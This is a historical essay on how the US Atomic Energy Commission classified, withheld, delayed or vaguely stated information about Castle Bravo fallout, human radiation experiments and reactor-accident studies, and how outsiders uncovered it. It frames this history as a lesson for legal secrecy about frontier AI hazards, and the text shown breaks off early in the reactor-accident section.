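# Official secrecy about nuclear safety hazards, its exposure, and the case of frontier AI

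## What the Atomic Energy Commission could keep secret

The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) was the United States agency that built the country's nuclear weapons from January 1947 to January 1975 and, from 1954, also promoted and regulated civilian nuclear power. In the 1950s and 1960s its officials kept from the public much of what they knew about two dangers. One was fallout, the radioactive particles that come down after a nuclear explosion, sometimes hundreds of kilometres away. It became a public issue after Castle Bravo, a hydrogen-bomb test in the Pacific in March 1954. The other was the damage a large reactor accident could do. Outsiders eventually learned of both, the AEC lost much of its standing, and Congress broke it up. The two episodes are relevant to governments now deciding how much of what officials and companies learn about the dangers of frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose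 AI models at a given time) should be secret by law.

### Two duties and one overseer

Congress created the AEC in the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, after a long fight largely over whether civilians or soldiers would run it (Mazuzan and Walker, *Controlling the Atom*, 1984). Civilians won, but the government kept tight control. It owned all fissionable material (the uranium and plutonium that can sustain a chain reaction) and the plants that made it, and everyone who worked for the AEC or its contractors had to pass a security investigation. Weapons took priority over civilian uses.

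The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 opened the field to private companies and changed the agency's position. Congress now wanted a commercial nuclear industry quickly, and it gave the AEC the job of encouraging one. It also gave the AEC the job of protecting the public from that industry's radiation. Walker (1992), in *Containing the Atom*, describes a small regulatory staff that tried to write rules strict enough to assure safety without frightening off investors. The same rules did not bind the AEC's weapons plants, and the director of regulation could offer advice about reactors that the agency owned but had no authority over them. (Walker's employer was the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which inherited the AEC's safety work; he writes that it placed no restrictions on him.)

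The AEC was under pressure to promote nuclear power. In 1956 Senator Albert Gore and Representative Chet Holifield, who thought the industry was growing too slowly, introduced a bill that would have made the AEC build six nuclear plants itself. The House narrowly defeated the bill, but the AEC still had to show that its own approach produced reactors. Any frank official statement about what a reactor accident might do would have come from this same agency.

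Most of the people who did the AEC's work were employed by contractors. In 1952 the AEC employed about 6,700 people and its contractors about 135,000; in 1969 the figures were about 7,200 and 125,000. Contractors ran the bomb factories and also the laboratories. The University of California operated Los Alamos and Livermore, which designed weapons, and consortiums of universities operated Argonne in Illinois and Brookhaven in New York. Brookhaven worked only on peaceful uses of atomic energy, and its scientists produced the 1957 study of reactor accidents that the AEC numbered WASH-740. Although universities ran these laboratories, the AEC owned them, paid for their research and could decide whether to release the results.

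The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy oversaw the AEC. It had nine senators and nine representatives, with no more than five from each house belonging to the same party. Both houses sent it every bill on atomic energy, and by the early 1960s it authorised the AEC's entire budget. The AEC had to keep the committee "fully and currently informed", a requirement that Walker writes it enforced aggressively. Because no other committee oversaw the agency, the AEC could not play one committee off against another, and worried members of Congress who did not sit on the Joint Committee had few means of pursuing their concerns.

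Secrecy added to the committee's importance. In the letter that opens its second semiannual report, the Atomic Energy Commission (1947) told Congress that it could not present some important phases of its programme in public and discussed them with the Joint Committee instead. This was a check on the agency, since eighteen legislators outside it could learn what it was hiding. The check was weak on safety, though, because the committee, like the AEC, wanted more reactors. Its members also wanted them to be safe, but they usually complained that AEC licensing held the industry back. When critics began to blame the committee for lax oversight in the later 1960s, the criticism drew it and the AEC closer together.

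### Dose, core melt and containment

Radiation dose is the amount of radiation energy a body absorbs, adjusted for how harmful that type of radiation is. American officials of the period usually measured it in roentgens or rems; scientists now mostly use the sievert, which equals 100 rems. A few hundred rems to the whole body within a short time will kill many of those exposed. Lower but still high doses can cause hair loss, sterility and cancer, and physicians knew this long before the 1950s. They were much less certain about small doses, because a few extra cancers years later are hard to detect among the many that would have occurred anyway.

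The AEC took its exposure limits from scientific bodies that recommended a "maximum permissible dose", and those bodies cut their figures sharply during the fallout debate of the late 1950s. An official could therefore truthfully say that an exposure was below the permissible limit while scientists disagreed about how much harm the limit allowed.

A reactor makes heat by splitting uranium atoms in its core, which consists of thousands of fuel rods with water flowing between them. The fragments of the split atoms are intensely radioactive and keep giving off heat after the operators stop the chain reaction. In the first moments this heat is about 6 or 7 percent of full power, or around 200 megawatts in a large modern plant. If a big pipe breaks and the water escapes, the rods heat up, and they melt unless fresh water reaches them. The emergency core cooling system floods the core to prevent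 this core melt. The reactor sits inside the containment, a sealed steel or concrete structure that should hold the steam and radioactive material if everything inside fails. The number of people a core melt would hurt depends first on whether the containment holds, and then on the weather and how many people live nearby.

### Restricted Data

In the United States, an official normally classifies information after judging that its release would harm national security. Classification limits the information by law to people with clearance. For nuclear information, Congress instead defined a category in the 1946 Act called Restricted Data. It covered all data on the manufacture or use of atomic weapons, the production of fissionable material, and the use of that material to produce power. The 1954 Act, *Public Law 703* (1954), kept the definition almost intact and added the design of weapons.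 It also has separate offences for communicating, receiving and disclosing such data.

Quist's *Security Classification of Information* identifies two features that make Restricted Data unique. First, the information is "born classified", meaning that anything that fits the definition is Restricted Data from the moment it exists, and the government's only power is to release it. Second, it does not matter who produced the information, so a private citizen with no clearance can generate Restricted Data at home and may commit a crime by passing it on.

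The AEC used this authority against people outside government. In March 1950 it asked *Scientific American* to cut parts of an article on the hydrogen bomb by the physicist Hans Bethe. The magazine removed several sentences and destroyed their printing plates, along with 3,000 copies it had already printed. According to Quist, the government has gone to court against an unwilling private party only once, in 1979, when it tried to stop *The Progressive* from publishing an article on the hydrogen bomb. It dropped the case after essentially the same information appeared elsewhere.

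The 1954 Act made declassification easier. Under the 1946 Act, the AEC could declassify data only if it could publish them without "adversely affecting the common defense and security". The 1954 Act allowed publication that did not carry "undue risk", which left more room for judgment. Congress also added "public understanding" to the reasons for spreading atomic information. The looser rules helped industry first. From 1955, companies could obtain permits to see Restricted Data useful for civilian reactors, but households that would live next to those reactors had no comparable way to see it.

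Neither definition mentions danger to health, and a finding that a certain dose causes cancer is plainly not a weapon secret. But in October 1947 two AEC officials explained to the agency's medical advisers that medical papers stayed classified if they contained nuclear constants for the heavy elements, or merely referred to classified technical papers. A report on what plutonium does to workers could hardly avoid such material. In this way secrecy spread from bombs to health hazards even when no one meant to hide the hazards.

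### The 1947 instruction

The AEC also had a less innocent reason for secrecy. During the war, doctors working for the Manhattan Project, the Army programme that built the first atomic bombs, had injected hospital patients with plutonium to learn how the body excretes it. In December 1946 one of the project's senior medical officers recommended releasing a report on two of the patients. The AEC took over a few weeks later, and in February 1947 one of its declassification officers refused to release it. He thought the report's coldly scientific manner would make a very poor impression on the public, and he feared a "devastating lawsuit"; his reasoning did not concern a foreign power.

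On 17 April 1947 Colonel O. G. Haywood of the AEC turned this reaction into an instruction to H. A. Fidler, who handled declassification. *Smoking gun targets radiation tests* (*Deseret News*, 1994) printed its key lines. Haywood wanted staff to withhold any document that referred to experiments on humans and "might have adverse effect on public opinion or result in legal suits", and to classify it as secret.

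Fidler's office at first took the order to cover routine health checks on plant workers, until a colonel in the medical programme said that it applied only where someone had deliberately put material into a human body. Reports on radiation and health still went to the AEC's insurance and public relations staff before release until at least April 1949. In February 1948 the insurance reviewers said that one report "might arouse some claim consciousness" among former employees, though they did not think that publishing it would unjustifiably harm the AEC.

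In September 1947 Albert Holland, the AEC's acting medical adviser, proposed extending secrecy well beyond experiments by grading as confidential every document that gave information on "known medical or public health hazards". Medical papers would be unclassified only if, among other things, they would not cause "mass hysteria on the part of employees or the public". There is no sign in the surviving notes that the AEC adopted the proposal, but it shows that a senior official could see a hazard to the public as a reason for secrecy in itself.

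All this became widely known through the Advisory Committee on Human Radiation Experiments (ACHRE), which President Bill Clinton set up in 1994 and which reported in 1995. It concluded that the AEC had decided in 1947 to keep the wartime experiments secret out of concern for public opinion and possible lawsuits, even where nobody had invoked national security. It also found that AEC officials told the public that only national security could justify secrecy, while internally they justified it on grounds of public relations and legal liability. According to the American Institute of Physics, the committee recommended compensation for people whose part in experiments the government had deliberately concealed to avoid liability or embarrassment.

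The finding has limits. According to the ACHRE notes, some officials may have believed that bad publicity would itself endanger national security, in which case they would not have seen avoiding it and protecting security as separate motives. The Department of Energy, which inherited the AEC's files, could find only fragments of the records of the insurance and declassification branches, according to its *DOE Openness* pages. Haywood's instruction covered experiments on people, so it is not evidence that officials hid fallout or reactor accidents for the same reasons. That would have to be shown from the records of those cases.

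Presidents have since adopted the opposite rule. President Ronald Reagan's executive order of April 1982 barred officials from classifying information to conceal violations of law, inefficiency or error, or to prevent embarrassment to a person, organisation or agency. Executive Order 13526, which President Barack Obama signed in December 2009 and which was still in force in 2025, contains the same prohibition. The Energy Department's 1998 regulations (*Classification prohibitions*, Code of Federal Regulations) apply it to Restricted Data and also forbid using that category to delay the release of information "bearing solely on the physical environment or public or worker ...".

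I would not expect these rules to have settled the matter on their own, had they existed in 1947.

The rules depend on the official's motive, so an official with a plausible security reason to classify a document may do so even if the document is also embarrassing. The word "solely" also matters, because a study of a reactor accident usually describes the reactor, which may itself provide a security reason. The rules cover only classification, which is one of several ways to keep a hazard from the public.

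### Four ways of not telling

*Classification* is the most formal kind of secrecy. Insiders who disclose a classified document to warn the public risk prison, and the agency can lawfully refuse an outside scientist who asks for it. But classification leaves a record, because an official has to mark the document, and people can later ask an official to remove the marking.

*Withholding* means keeping back information that is not classified. An official can do this without a classification stamp, by calling a report an unfinished draft or just not sending it out. In 1951 the Air Force's surgeon general passed on conclusions about the effects of whole-body radiation, noting that they were not classified but "should not be given general publicity". Withholding helps to explain why figures on classification can mislead. In 1955 the chairman of the AEC's medical advisers reported that less than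 5 percent of its medical programme was classified; two months earlier, another adviser had told a Senate subcommittee that a considerable amount of information had not reached doctors and scientists "for one reason or another". Until Congress passed the Freedom of Information Act in 1966, citizens had no general right to demand unclassified records. Agencies can still refuse some requests for reasons other than national security, according to the ACHRE chapter on secrecy. Drafts are among the exemptions. The AEC relied on withholding in 1965, when it did not publish its revision of WASH-740.

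*Delay* gives the public information after it has stopped being useful. In 1950 the AEC approved a fuller report on the plutonium injections, but only for limited circulation. The report's data became the basis for plutonium safety procedures across the industry, yet ACHRE found that the public could not get the report until 1971. Officials who delay can always say, sometimes truthfully, that they intend to publish.

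The last way is to state a finding so *vaguely* that it misleads, even though everything in the statement may be true. ACHRE describes officials who collected the bones of stillborn infants for fallout research under a cover story, and who told themselves that they were not deceiving anyone because part of the story was true. A reassurance that exposures are within permissible limits can mislead in the same way if it leaves out how the limits were set or how many people came close to them. This is the hardest of the four for outsiders to fight because a reassuring statement, unlike a refusal, gives them no particular reason to ask for a document.

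## Fallout from the Castle Bravo test

The AEC's chairman, Lewis Strauss, described the Castle Bravo accident to reporters thirty days after it happened, and the AEC never denied that the test had contaminated inhabited islands. But Strauss gave no radiation doses and no estimate of the contaminated area. The AEC did not publish those figures until February 1955, after scientists outside the American government had begun to work them out. An enemy could have learned little about the bomb from most of what the AEC withheld in the meantime, but a good deal from the chemical composition of the fallout. This makes the secrecy about Bravo harder to judge than the secrecy about human experiments.

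### The test and the people downwind

The device stood on a man-made islet on the reef of Bikini Atoll, in the Marshall Islands, which the United States governed as a United Nations trust territory. It exploded early on 1 March 1954 with a force of 15 megatons (15 million tons of TNT). Its planners had expected about 6, according to the National Security Archive's *60th Anniversary of Castle BRAVO Nuclear Test* (2014), a collection of declassified documents with commentary. The fireball touched the reef and drew up millions of tons of coral and sand. These particles carried the bomb's radioactivity and were heavy enough to fall within hours, while still intensely radioactive. Debris from an explosion high in the air stays aloft for days or months and loses most of its radioactivity before it lands.

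The wind was a concern before the test. According to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Castle Bravo* (2017), the military task force's commander, General Percy Clarkson, and its scientific director, Alvin Graves, went ahead despite an increased risk to the inhabited islands. About five hours after the explosion, a fine white powder began to fall on Rongelap, an atoll roughly 100 miles to the east. Jeton Anjain, a Marshallese senator, later testified that children played in it as if it were snow, and ate it.

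The task force evacuated 28 American weather personnel from Rongerik and 236 islanders from Rongelap, Ailingnae and Utirik. The people of Rongelap left two days after the test, and those of Utirik were still waiting on the beach on 3 March. In a memorandum for the commissioners, Atomic Energy Commission (1966) staff reported estimated whole-body doses of about 175 roentgens for the 64 people on Rongelap, 69 for 18 others who were visiting Ailingnae, and 14 for 157 people on Utirik. At the time of the test, the AEC allowed its own workers 3.9 roentgens, so even the Utirik dose was more than three times the limit.

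*Castle Bravo* (Kunkle and Ristvet 2013), a history published by the Defense Department's threat reduction agency, puts the number of overexposed island residents at about 665, which means that some 400 of them were not among the evacuees.

The worst injury took ten years to appear. Fresh fallout contains radioactive iodine, which the body collects in the thyroid. A child's thyroid is small, so the same amount of iodine gives it a larger dose. The AEC memorandum estimated that the thyroids of the Rongelap children had received 700 to 1,400 rem. Doctors from Brookhaven found the first thyroid nodules in March 1964, and by 1966 they had found them in 13 of the 19 people who had been under ten and on Rongelap in 1954. A 40-year-old woman had thyroid cancer, and two boys had stopped growing normally because their thyroids were failing. The doctors found no nodules among 40 Utirik children of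 the same ages and three among 194 unexposed people, all in people over 47. The study group was small, but a difference of 13 in 19 against none in 40 is unlikely to be due to chance.

The other victims were 23 Japanese fishermen. Their boat, the *Fukuryu Maru* or *Lucky Dragon*, was about 80 miles east of Bikini when ash began to fall on it an hour and a half after the explosion. The crew did not know what it was. They were sick by the time they returned to the port of Yaizu on 14 March, and their radioactive catch went to market. Later research estimated their dose at about 290 roentgens. One of them, Aikichi Kuboyama, died of liver disease that September, and doctors still dispute how far radiation caused it.

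### What officials knew in March and what Strauss said

The government planned for secrecy from the start. In November 1952, before the previous hydrogen test became public, AEC officials told President-elect Dwight Eisenhower that they would say only that the test series had included "experiments contributing to thermonuclear weapons research". Eisenhower saw no reason to tell the Russians anything, according to the agency's official history, Hewlett and Holl's *A History of the United States Atomic Energy Commission*. For the 1954 series, the government announced only that it would hold tests in the Pacific.

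Officials received information quickly after Bravo. Monitors were taking soil samples on Utirik by 3 March, and a survey party landed on Rongelap on 9 March. Kunkle and Ristvet reproduce a reconstruction of the whole fallout pattern made several days after the explosion. Within a week of the test, the government had set up Project 4.1, a secret medical study of the exposed islanders. According to later historians, its members neither asked for consent nor explained that they were conducting a study. On 17 March, three days after the boat reached Yaizu, State Department and AEC officials were already discussing liability and likely Japanese claims.

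Strauss flew to the Pacific, saw the second shot of the series on 26 March, and reported to Eisenhower on 30 March. The next day he spoke to reporters at the president's news conference. He began *Statement by Lewis L. Strauss* (Strauss, 1954) by explaining that the president had authorised him to release the parts of the report that would not compromise "information vital to our national security".

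He did tell the public a good deal. He explained how an explosion near the ground sucks up material that becomes radioactive and drifts downwind. He named Rongelap, Rongerik and Utirik, gave the number of people on them, and admitted that the yield had surprised the scientists. In answer to a question, he said that a hydrogen bomb could destroy any city, which alarmed people more than anything he had said about the islands.

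Much of the rest of what Strauss said was wrong or incomplete. He said the yield was "about double" the estimate, without giving either number, when it was two and a half times the estimate. He blamed the contamination on wind that "failed to follow the predictions". According to the National Security Archive's account of Kunkle and Ristvet's findings, the fallout landed nearby because the explosion was like a volcano, not because the wind shifted. If that is correct, better forecasting would not have saved Rongelap, and the decision to fire so large a device on a reef caused the contamination.

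Strauss also said, based on what the skipper had reportedly seen and heard, that the *Lucky Dragon* "must have been well within the danger area". The National Security Archive places the boat 14 miles outside the area and says the Navy had drawn the boundary to keep foreign observers away, not to protect anyone's health. After the accident, the Navy enlarged the zone from 57,000 to 570,000 square miles. The museum's account still places the boat inside the zone, as Strauss did.

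Strauss said the task force had "promptly" evacuated the islanders. That December he wrote to Secretary of State John Foster Dulles that it had done so "immediately", although the people of Rongelap had spent two days in the fallout.

Strauss reported that the 236 islanders had seemed to him "well and happy" and that the doctors expected no illness. He selectively pointed out that none of the 28 weathermen had burns, whereas the 1966 AEC memorandum describes burns on the necks, heads, arms and feet of Marshallese whose damp skin had caught the dust. Such burns usually appear about two weeks after exposure, so the doctors on Kwajalein, where the islanders were staying, would have seen them before Strauss spoke. He suggested that the fishermen's skin lesions came from the chemical action of the coral dust, not radioactivity. The AEC later attributed the islanders' burns, from the same dust,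 to radiation.

Officials continued to withhold bad news after the press conference. On 8 May an AEC medical report concluded from the fishermen's urine samples and blood counts that it was "unwise to assume at this point that all will recover". The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy received a copy, with a request to keep it quiet because publicity would have "unfavorable repercussions". Strauss had said in March that the only contaminated fish were those in the boat's open hold. In July a Food and Drug Administration official told the State Department that a West Coast cannery had found three radioactive tuna from Japan, and the department decided not to tell even its embassy in Tokyo.

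The Marshallese had meanwhile petitioned the United Nations to stop the tests or at least to take all possible precautions. The AEC and the State Department prepared a reply that called the requests "eminently reasonable" but added that there was no medical reason to expect permanent effects on the islanders' general health. That forecast may have been honest, since in 1954 nobody had seen what radioactive iodine did to children at these doses. But the officials did not say how uncertain it was.

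### Eleven months to a public report

The AEC published a fuller account on 15 February 1955. *The Effects of High-Yield Nuclear Explosions*, introduced by Strauss (1955), summarized what the agency had learned, including material that it said had been classified until then. It described a cigar-shaped area about 220 miles long and up to 40 miles wide, of which some 7,000 square miles had been so contaminated that survival might have depended on prompt evacuation or shelter. According to the report, a person outdoors for the first 36 hours would have received 5,000 roentgens ten miles downwind, 2,300 in the north-west of Rongelap Atoll, about 500 at 160 miles and 300 at 190 miles. At 500 roentgens, the AEC expected about half of the people who took no precautions to be in serious danger of dying.

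| | What officials had in 1954 | Strauss, 31 March 1954 | AEC, 15 February 1955 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yield | 15 megatons, against about 6 expected | "About double" the estimate | "Very large"; hydrogen weapons in general yield millions of tons |
| Contaminated area | A reconstruction within days | No figure | About 7,000 square miles in serious danger |
| Doses | Readings from the atolls from early March | No figures | Figures at distances from 10 to 190 miles |
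| Protection | Civil defence staff asking for a public statement | No advice | Shelter, washing, care with food |

The islanders narrowly escaped a lethal dose. In the south of Rongelap Atoll, where the village was, the 36-hour dose was about 150 roentgens. In the north it was more than ten times as high and would have killed almost anyone there. Yet the AEC presented its casualty estimates as what would have happened if the area "had been populated". Nobody did live in the zone of highest dose, but a reader could easily have missed that there was a village on its edge.

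Minutes of the 3 February meeting of the National Security Council (1955), the president's committee on defence and foreign policy, show how the release came about. Strauss told the council that the statement had been "long in preparation" and that the Operations Coordinating Board, a group of senior officials who made sure agencies carried out national security policy, had worked it over carefully. He said the civil defence people "have been screaming for months" for something like it.

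Eisenhower asked whether there was any good reason to keep silent. He saw reason to move quickly because the British government was about to publish its own account. He did not want Americans to learn about fallout from the British, especially as Washington would probably have to admit that the British account was substantially right. The president's adviser Robert Cutler feared that several statements at once would "snowball the sense of danger", and worried about how Moscow and Beijing would take them. Defense Secretary Charles Wilson mentioned Canada and the risk of public concern. Joseph Dodge, a former budget director, feared that the public would demand more money for civil defence. Eisenhower replied sharply to Dodge that the administration had "woefully underplayed" the subject.

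The council agreed to release the statement before 15 February and told other agencies to hold their own announcements until it had seen a report on the "psychological reactions". When the National Security Council (1955) discussed the statement again on 10 February, Strauss had shortened it. He had cut a map, because its legend would be hard to read in print, and the references to genetic damage, because the draft showed how little anyone knew about it. Dulles thought the shorter version "more reassuring in tone". The AEC must have restored some of the material on genetics, since the published report has three paragraphs on it. In them, the AEC acknowledges a wide range of opinion and then reports that its advisers did not expect serious effects on the population.

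These minutes show Strauss arguing in February 1955 for publication within about a week, so they do not support the simplest story, that he suppressed the report. The White House and the State Department were as responsible as the AEC for the delay at this stage, and officials cited concerns about allies, adversaries, budgets and public fear. Only Eisenhower objected on weapons grounds. In a note of 2 February, he called the draft excellent but questioned its many specific figures on weapon sizes, which might hint at the range of American tests. It is less clear who held up the work between the spring and the winter of 1954. Strauss told reporters on 17 December that his staff was still studying fallout, but civil defence officials had by then been asking for months, so incomplete science cannot be the whole explanation.

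The officials' fear of foreign exploitation had some basis. According to *Specific Treatment of the Fall-Out Announcement* (1955), a confidential summary of reactions, East German radio used the report the day after its release to argue against West Germany's ratifying the Paris Accords, the agreements that would bring it into NATO. The Operations Coordinating Board's *Overseas Reaction to the AEC Report* (1955) went to the council on 2 March, with a warning that it covered only short-term reactions. A propaganda broadcast is a real harm, but a small one compared with several months in which American householders did not know to stay in the basement.

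The AEC also presented the hazard as something an enemy might inflict on Americans. It told them that all the tests so far had given them, on average, about as much radiation as one chest X-ray, and that there was no reason to believe that testing had created "any serious public hazard" from swallowed fallout or genetic damage. The average covered only the United States, so it left out the people who had received the most radiation. The claim that there was no serious hazard turned out to be false for the children of Rongelap, who had swallowed and inhaled radioactive iodine.

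### Strauss's defence in 1959

Critics kept bringing up the delay. In March 1959 Strauss, who had left the AEC and was seeking Senate confirmation as Secretary of Commerce, gave the White House press secretary, James Hagerty, material to refute the charge that the AEC had withheld fallout data. Strauss argued that he had spoken to the press within hours of returning from the Pacific, that "a full disclosure was made of everything that was known", and that in February 1955 the AEC had released everything it had found since. He added that he had asked the National Academy of Sciences for an independent study of radiation, which the Rockefeller Foundation paid for, and that Congress had held detailed hearings in 1956 and 1957.

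Strauss could not have meant that he held back nothing in March 1954, because he told reporters at the time that he was releasing only portions of his report. If he meant that he held back nothing about health, the claim is still wrong. He gave no doses, although monitors had been on the atolls for four weeks, and no contaminated area, although the task force had drawn one.

The second claim is closer to the truth but still too strong. Strauss had introduced the 1955 report as information that "can be made public at this time", but the council had watched him shorten it. *Suggested Foreword by Admiral Strauss for AEC Basic Statement*, which he also drafted, described a policy of giving people "maximum knowledge" of the dangers of nuclear war and presented the results as having "now become available". The civil defence officials would have found this account hard to accept.

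Strauss's later evidence is better. The Academy's study was independent, though it came out in June 1956, not in the summer of 1955 as he remembered. The AEC also published its medical surveys of the islanders, the first in August 1955 for 15 cents, and the doctors wrote for the *Journal of the American Medical Association*. After that, anyone could follow the health of the Rongelap people. The fair charge against Strauss is that he disclosed information late and selectively, and then described this as full disclosure.

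### How outsiders worked out the hazard

The AEC could keep its own measurements secret, but it did not control the ash on the *Lucky Dragon*. Japanese doctors and scientists began to examine the crew and the boat soon after it docked. Among them was Kenjiro Kimura, a chemist at the University of Tokyo who in 1940 had helped to discover uranium-237, a short-lived form of uranium. His group separated the ash into its elements and identified the radioactive substances by the type of radiation they gave off and how fast it faded. They found fragments of split uranium atoms, as they would have after any atomic explosion, and also uranium-237.

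In cables sent between 21 and 23 March, the American embassy in Tokyo reported that sensitive data on the fallout had reached the Japanese press, and complained of an "irresponsible" attitude to security. In May the Japanese foreign ministry explained that the fallout's composition had become public because Japan had no atomic secrecy rules. Merril Eisenbud, the AEC's health and safety chief, had arrived on 22 March to help, but the Americans would not tell the Japanese doctors what was in the ash, and the Japanese gave the Americans only small samples and limited access to the patients. The patients feared that American doctors would treat them as experimental material.

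Eisenbud reported an exposure of around 70 roentgens but thought the true dose might be two, ten or even a hundred times higher. The later figure of 290 roentgens is about four times his estimate. A joint examination might have settled the size of the dose within weeks, while doctors were deciding on treatment.

Joseph Rotblat, a Polish-born physicist in London who had left the wartime bomb project in 1944, received data on the ash from a Japanese biophysicist, Yasushi Nishiwaki. The ash's composition puzzled him. People then generally thought a hydrogen bomb was a small fission bomb that set off a large amount of fusion. Fission splits heavy atoms and leaves radioactive fragments, whereas fusion joins light atoms and leaves hardly any, so such a bomb should have produced relatively little radioactive fallout for its size.

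Rotblat proposed that the bomb had a third stage. Ordinary uranium is almost all uranium-238, which does not sustain a chain reaction but can be split by the very fast neutrons that fusion releases. If the designers had surrounded the fusion fuel with ordinary uranium, the fusion would cause a second, much larger burst of fission, producing a huge quantity of radioactive fragments. The presence of uranium-237 in the fallout strongly supports this, because a fast neutron that strikes uranium-238 sometimes knocks out a neutron instead of splitting the atom, leaving uranium-237 behind. Rotblat published the argument in the spring of 1955, after the AEC's report. He was right about the three stages, and fission is now usually estimated to have supplied about 10 of Bravo's 15 megatons.

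Ralph Lapp, an American physicist who had also worked on the wartime project, instead asked how much land one bomb could make dangerous. In the winter of 1954–55 he published estimates of thousands of square miles in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*. Strauss's own statement contained useful clues to the answer. He had named the islands, and a map showed that people a hundred miles or more from Bikini had needed evacuation. He had also said that the yield was far above the estimate and that the wind carried the debris in one direction, so the area had to be long and narrow. The AEC's figure of 7,000 square miles soon confirmed that Lapp had the right order of magnitude.

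In a 2002 interview, Lapp credited the *Lucky Dragon*, which he said "blew the lid off secrecy" because the AEC could not keep the boat's story secret. This seems right. Bravo also exposed more than two hundred islanders, but they were in American custody on Kwajalein, while the fishermen went home to a country with a free press and good radiochemists. If the boat had been somewhere else that morning, outsiders would probably have waited much longer for a sample of the ash.

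### When hazard data are also design data

The best argument for secrecy about Bravo is that the composition of the fallout could reveal the bomb's design. A doctor treating a contaminated patient wants to know which radioactive substances are in the dust, and how much of each, because strontium settles in bone and iodine in the thyroid. A weapons designer in another country could use the same list to work out which materials were in the bomb and what kind of neutrons passed through them. Rotblat, who had no access to secret documents, deduced the three-stage design from the list. The information was Restricted Data, the legal category for nuclear weapons information, and officials had a real security reason for refusing it to the Japanese doctors.

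The concern was not new. After the hydrogen test of November 1952, the AEC noted with relief that the cloud had stayed over the Pacific for seven days, which made it hard for the Soviet Union to collect samples. American officials knew the value of such samples because they were collecting Soviet ones. In his March 1954 statement, Strauss told reporters that the Soviet device of August 1953 had drawn part of its force from fusion, which the United States had learned largely by analysing airborne debris.

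The overlap extends beyond the ash to the AEC's dose figures, which can also yield design information, as a rough calculation shows. By a rule of thumb in weapons-effects work, the fission fragments from one kiloton of explosive force, spread evenly over one square mile, give about 3,000 roentgens an hour at one hour after the explosion. The rate then falls as *t* to the power −1.2, where *t* is the number of hours since the explosion. A person outdoors from the fifth hour to the forty-first would receive about 1.25 times the dose from one hour at the initial rate.

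The 36-hour doses that the AEC published for places along the centre of the pattern ranged from 300 to 5,000 roentgens. Suppose, cautiously, an average of 500 over the 7,000 square miles. The initial rate would then be 500 ÷ 1.25, or 400 roentgens an hour, and the fission needed to produce it would be:

400 × 7,000 ÷ 3,000 ≈ 930 kilotons

This is nearly a megaton, more than forty times the energy of an early atomic bomb, and it includes only the debris that fell in the most dangerous area. A physicist would not expect a fission trigger alone to release that much, so one who had read only the AEC's report could have suspected that the bomb's outer casing was undergoing fission too. The calculation is crude and the average dose is a guess, but the result would have to be wrong by a factor of ten or more to change the conclusion.

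The AEC published the doses and the area in February 1955, so it evidently did not think the risk of revealing the design was prohibitive. Nobody in the two council meetings argued that publication would give away the design. This weakens the argument a strict defender of secrecy could make for the whole delay, which is that the AEC was right to hold back everything Strauss left out in March 1954 because doses and areas reveal the amount of fission, and the amount of fission reveals the design.

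The Soviet Union could also have learned most of this without American help. According to the museum, traces of Bravo's debris turned up in Japan, India, Australia and parts of Europe, and the press reported on the Japanese analysis from March 1954. The Soviet Union tested its own two-stage hydrogen bomb in November 1955. How much its designers learned from fallout samples is uncertain, but American silence could hardly have hindered them much when the Japanese results were already public. Secrecy could still withhold confirmation. A Soviet analyst might have wondered whether the Tokyo results were accurate or whether the ash was typical, and an official American list would have removed the doubt. Withholding that confirmation had some value, but on this evidence not enough to justify leaving householders and doctors uninformed.

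### What the AEC could have published

The facts about people most clearly carried no information about the bomb's design. They included the doses on the inhabited islands, the dates of the evacuations, the burns, the blood counts and the doctors' doubts about the fishermen. The dose at a village depends on the wind and the distance as well as on the bomb, so a few doses are not enough to calculate the total amount of fission. Strauss could have released these facts on 31 March with a warning that they were preliminary. It would have been embarrassing to admit that islanders had received more than forty times the limit for AEC workers, but after 14 March the world already knew that something had gone badly wrong.

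Advice on protection was equally harmless to publish, since none of it depended on how the bomb worked, and it mattered to far more people. In 1955 the AEC told Americans that a basement cuts the radiation to about a tenth, and that an old-fashioned cyclone cellar under three feet of earth cuts it to about a five-thousandth. It also told them to treat visible ash as radioactive, wash it off and keep it out of their food. People needed this advice because a bomb on one city could endanger people 190 miles away who had seen and heard nothing. The government understood this by 1954, when it laid Bravo's fallout over a map of the north-eastern United States, according to the National Security Archive's *Castle BRAVO at 70* (2024). If there had been a nuclear attack between the spring of 1954 and February 1955, people far downwind might have died for lack of a page of instructions that the government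 could have written.

The contaminated area falls between these cases and the ash. A detailed map with dose contours would have let an analyst improve on the calculation above, so there was a case for withholding it. A rounded statement, such as that dangerous fallout could cover several thousand square miles and reach nearly 200 miles downwind, would have been almost as useful for civil defence and much less useful to an enemy. The AEC could have said this in April 1954. It released more precise figures ten months later, which suggests it would not have considered the rounded ones dangerous to release.

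The decision to withhold the composition of the ash is harder to judge. In the first days, before the Japanese results came out, officials had a defensible reason for it. Even then, the AEC could have given the Japanese doctors a list of the fission fragments that matter most in the body, such as strontium and iodine, with rough amounts, and left out uranium-237. Any fission explosion produces these fragments, and scientists had known about them for years. The doctors would have had a less exact account of the radiation in the first weeks, when uranium-237 contributes to the dose, but they would have known what to look for in bone marrow and thyroid.

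The Americans chose a general refusal, which gained them very little because Kimura and his colleagues had the ash and could analyse it themselves. Nobody outside the government could do the same with the AEC's next withheld estimate, which concerned reactor accidents that had not happened and so had left no debris to analyse.

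## How the update of the reactor-accident study was withheld

In 1964 and 1965, scientists at Brookhaven National Laboratory calculated what could happen if the core of a large power reactor melted and every safety system failed. They were updating WASH-740, the 1957 study of the same question, for the bigger plants that utilities had begun to order. The results were worse than in 1957. The AEC's commissioners left the results unclassified but did not publish them. They sent Congress a two-page letter with no damage figures, and one commissioner told a member of the public that no new report existed. Walker reconstructed these decisions from the AEC's minutes and internal memoranda.

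### The 1957 study and the insurance law

Brookhaven did the original study because reactor companies could not buy enough insurance. The companies told the government that they could never rule out a major accident, and that such an accident could cost far more than private insurers were able to pay. The insurers offered up to $60 million, well above anything they had offered against other hazards. The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy drafted a law under which the government would add $500 million. James Ramey, then the committee's staff director, suggested that sum, which Walker calls rather arbitrary. The sum was a compromise between the AEC and the industry, which wanted no limit, and members of Congress who did not want to write plant owners a "blank check". The law became the Price-Anderson Act, named after Representative Melvin Price and Senator Clinton Anderson.

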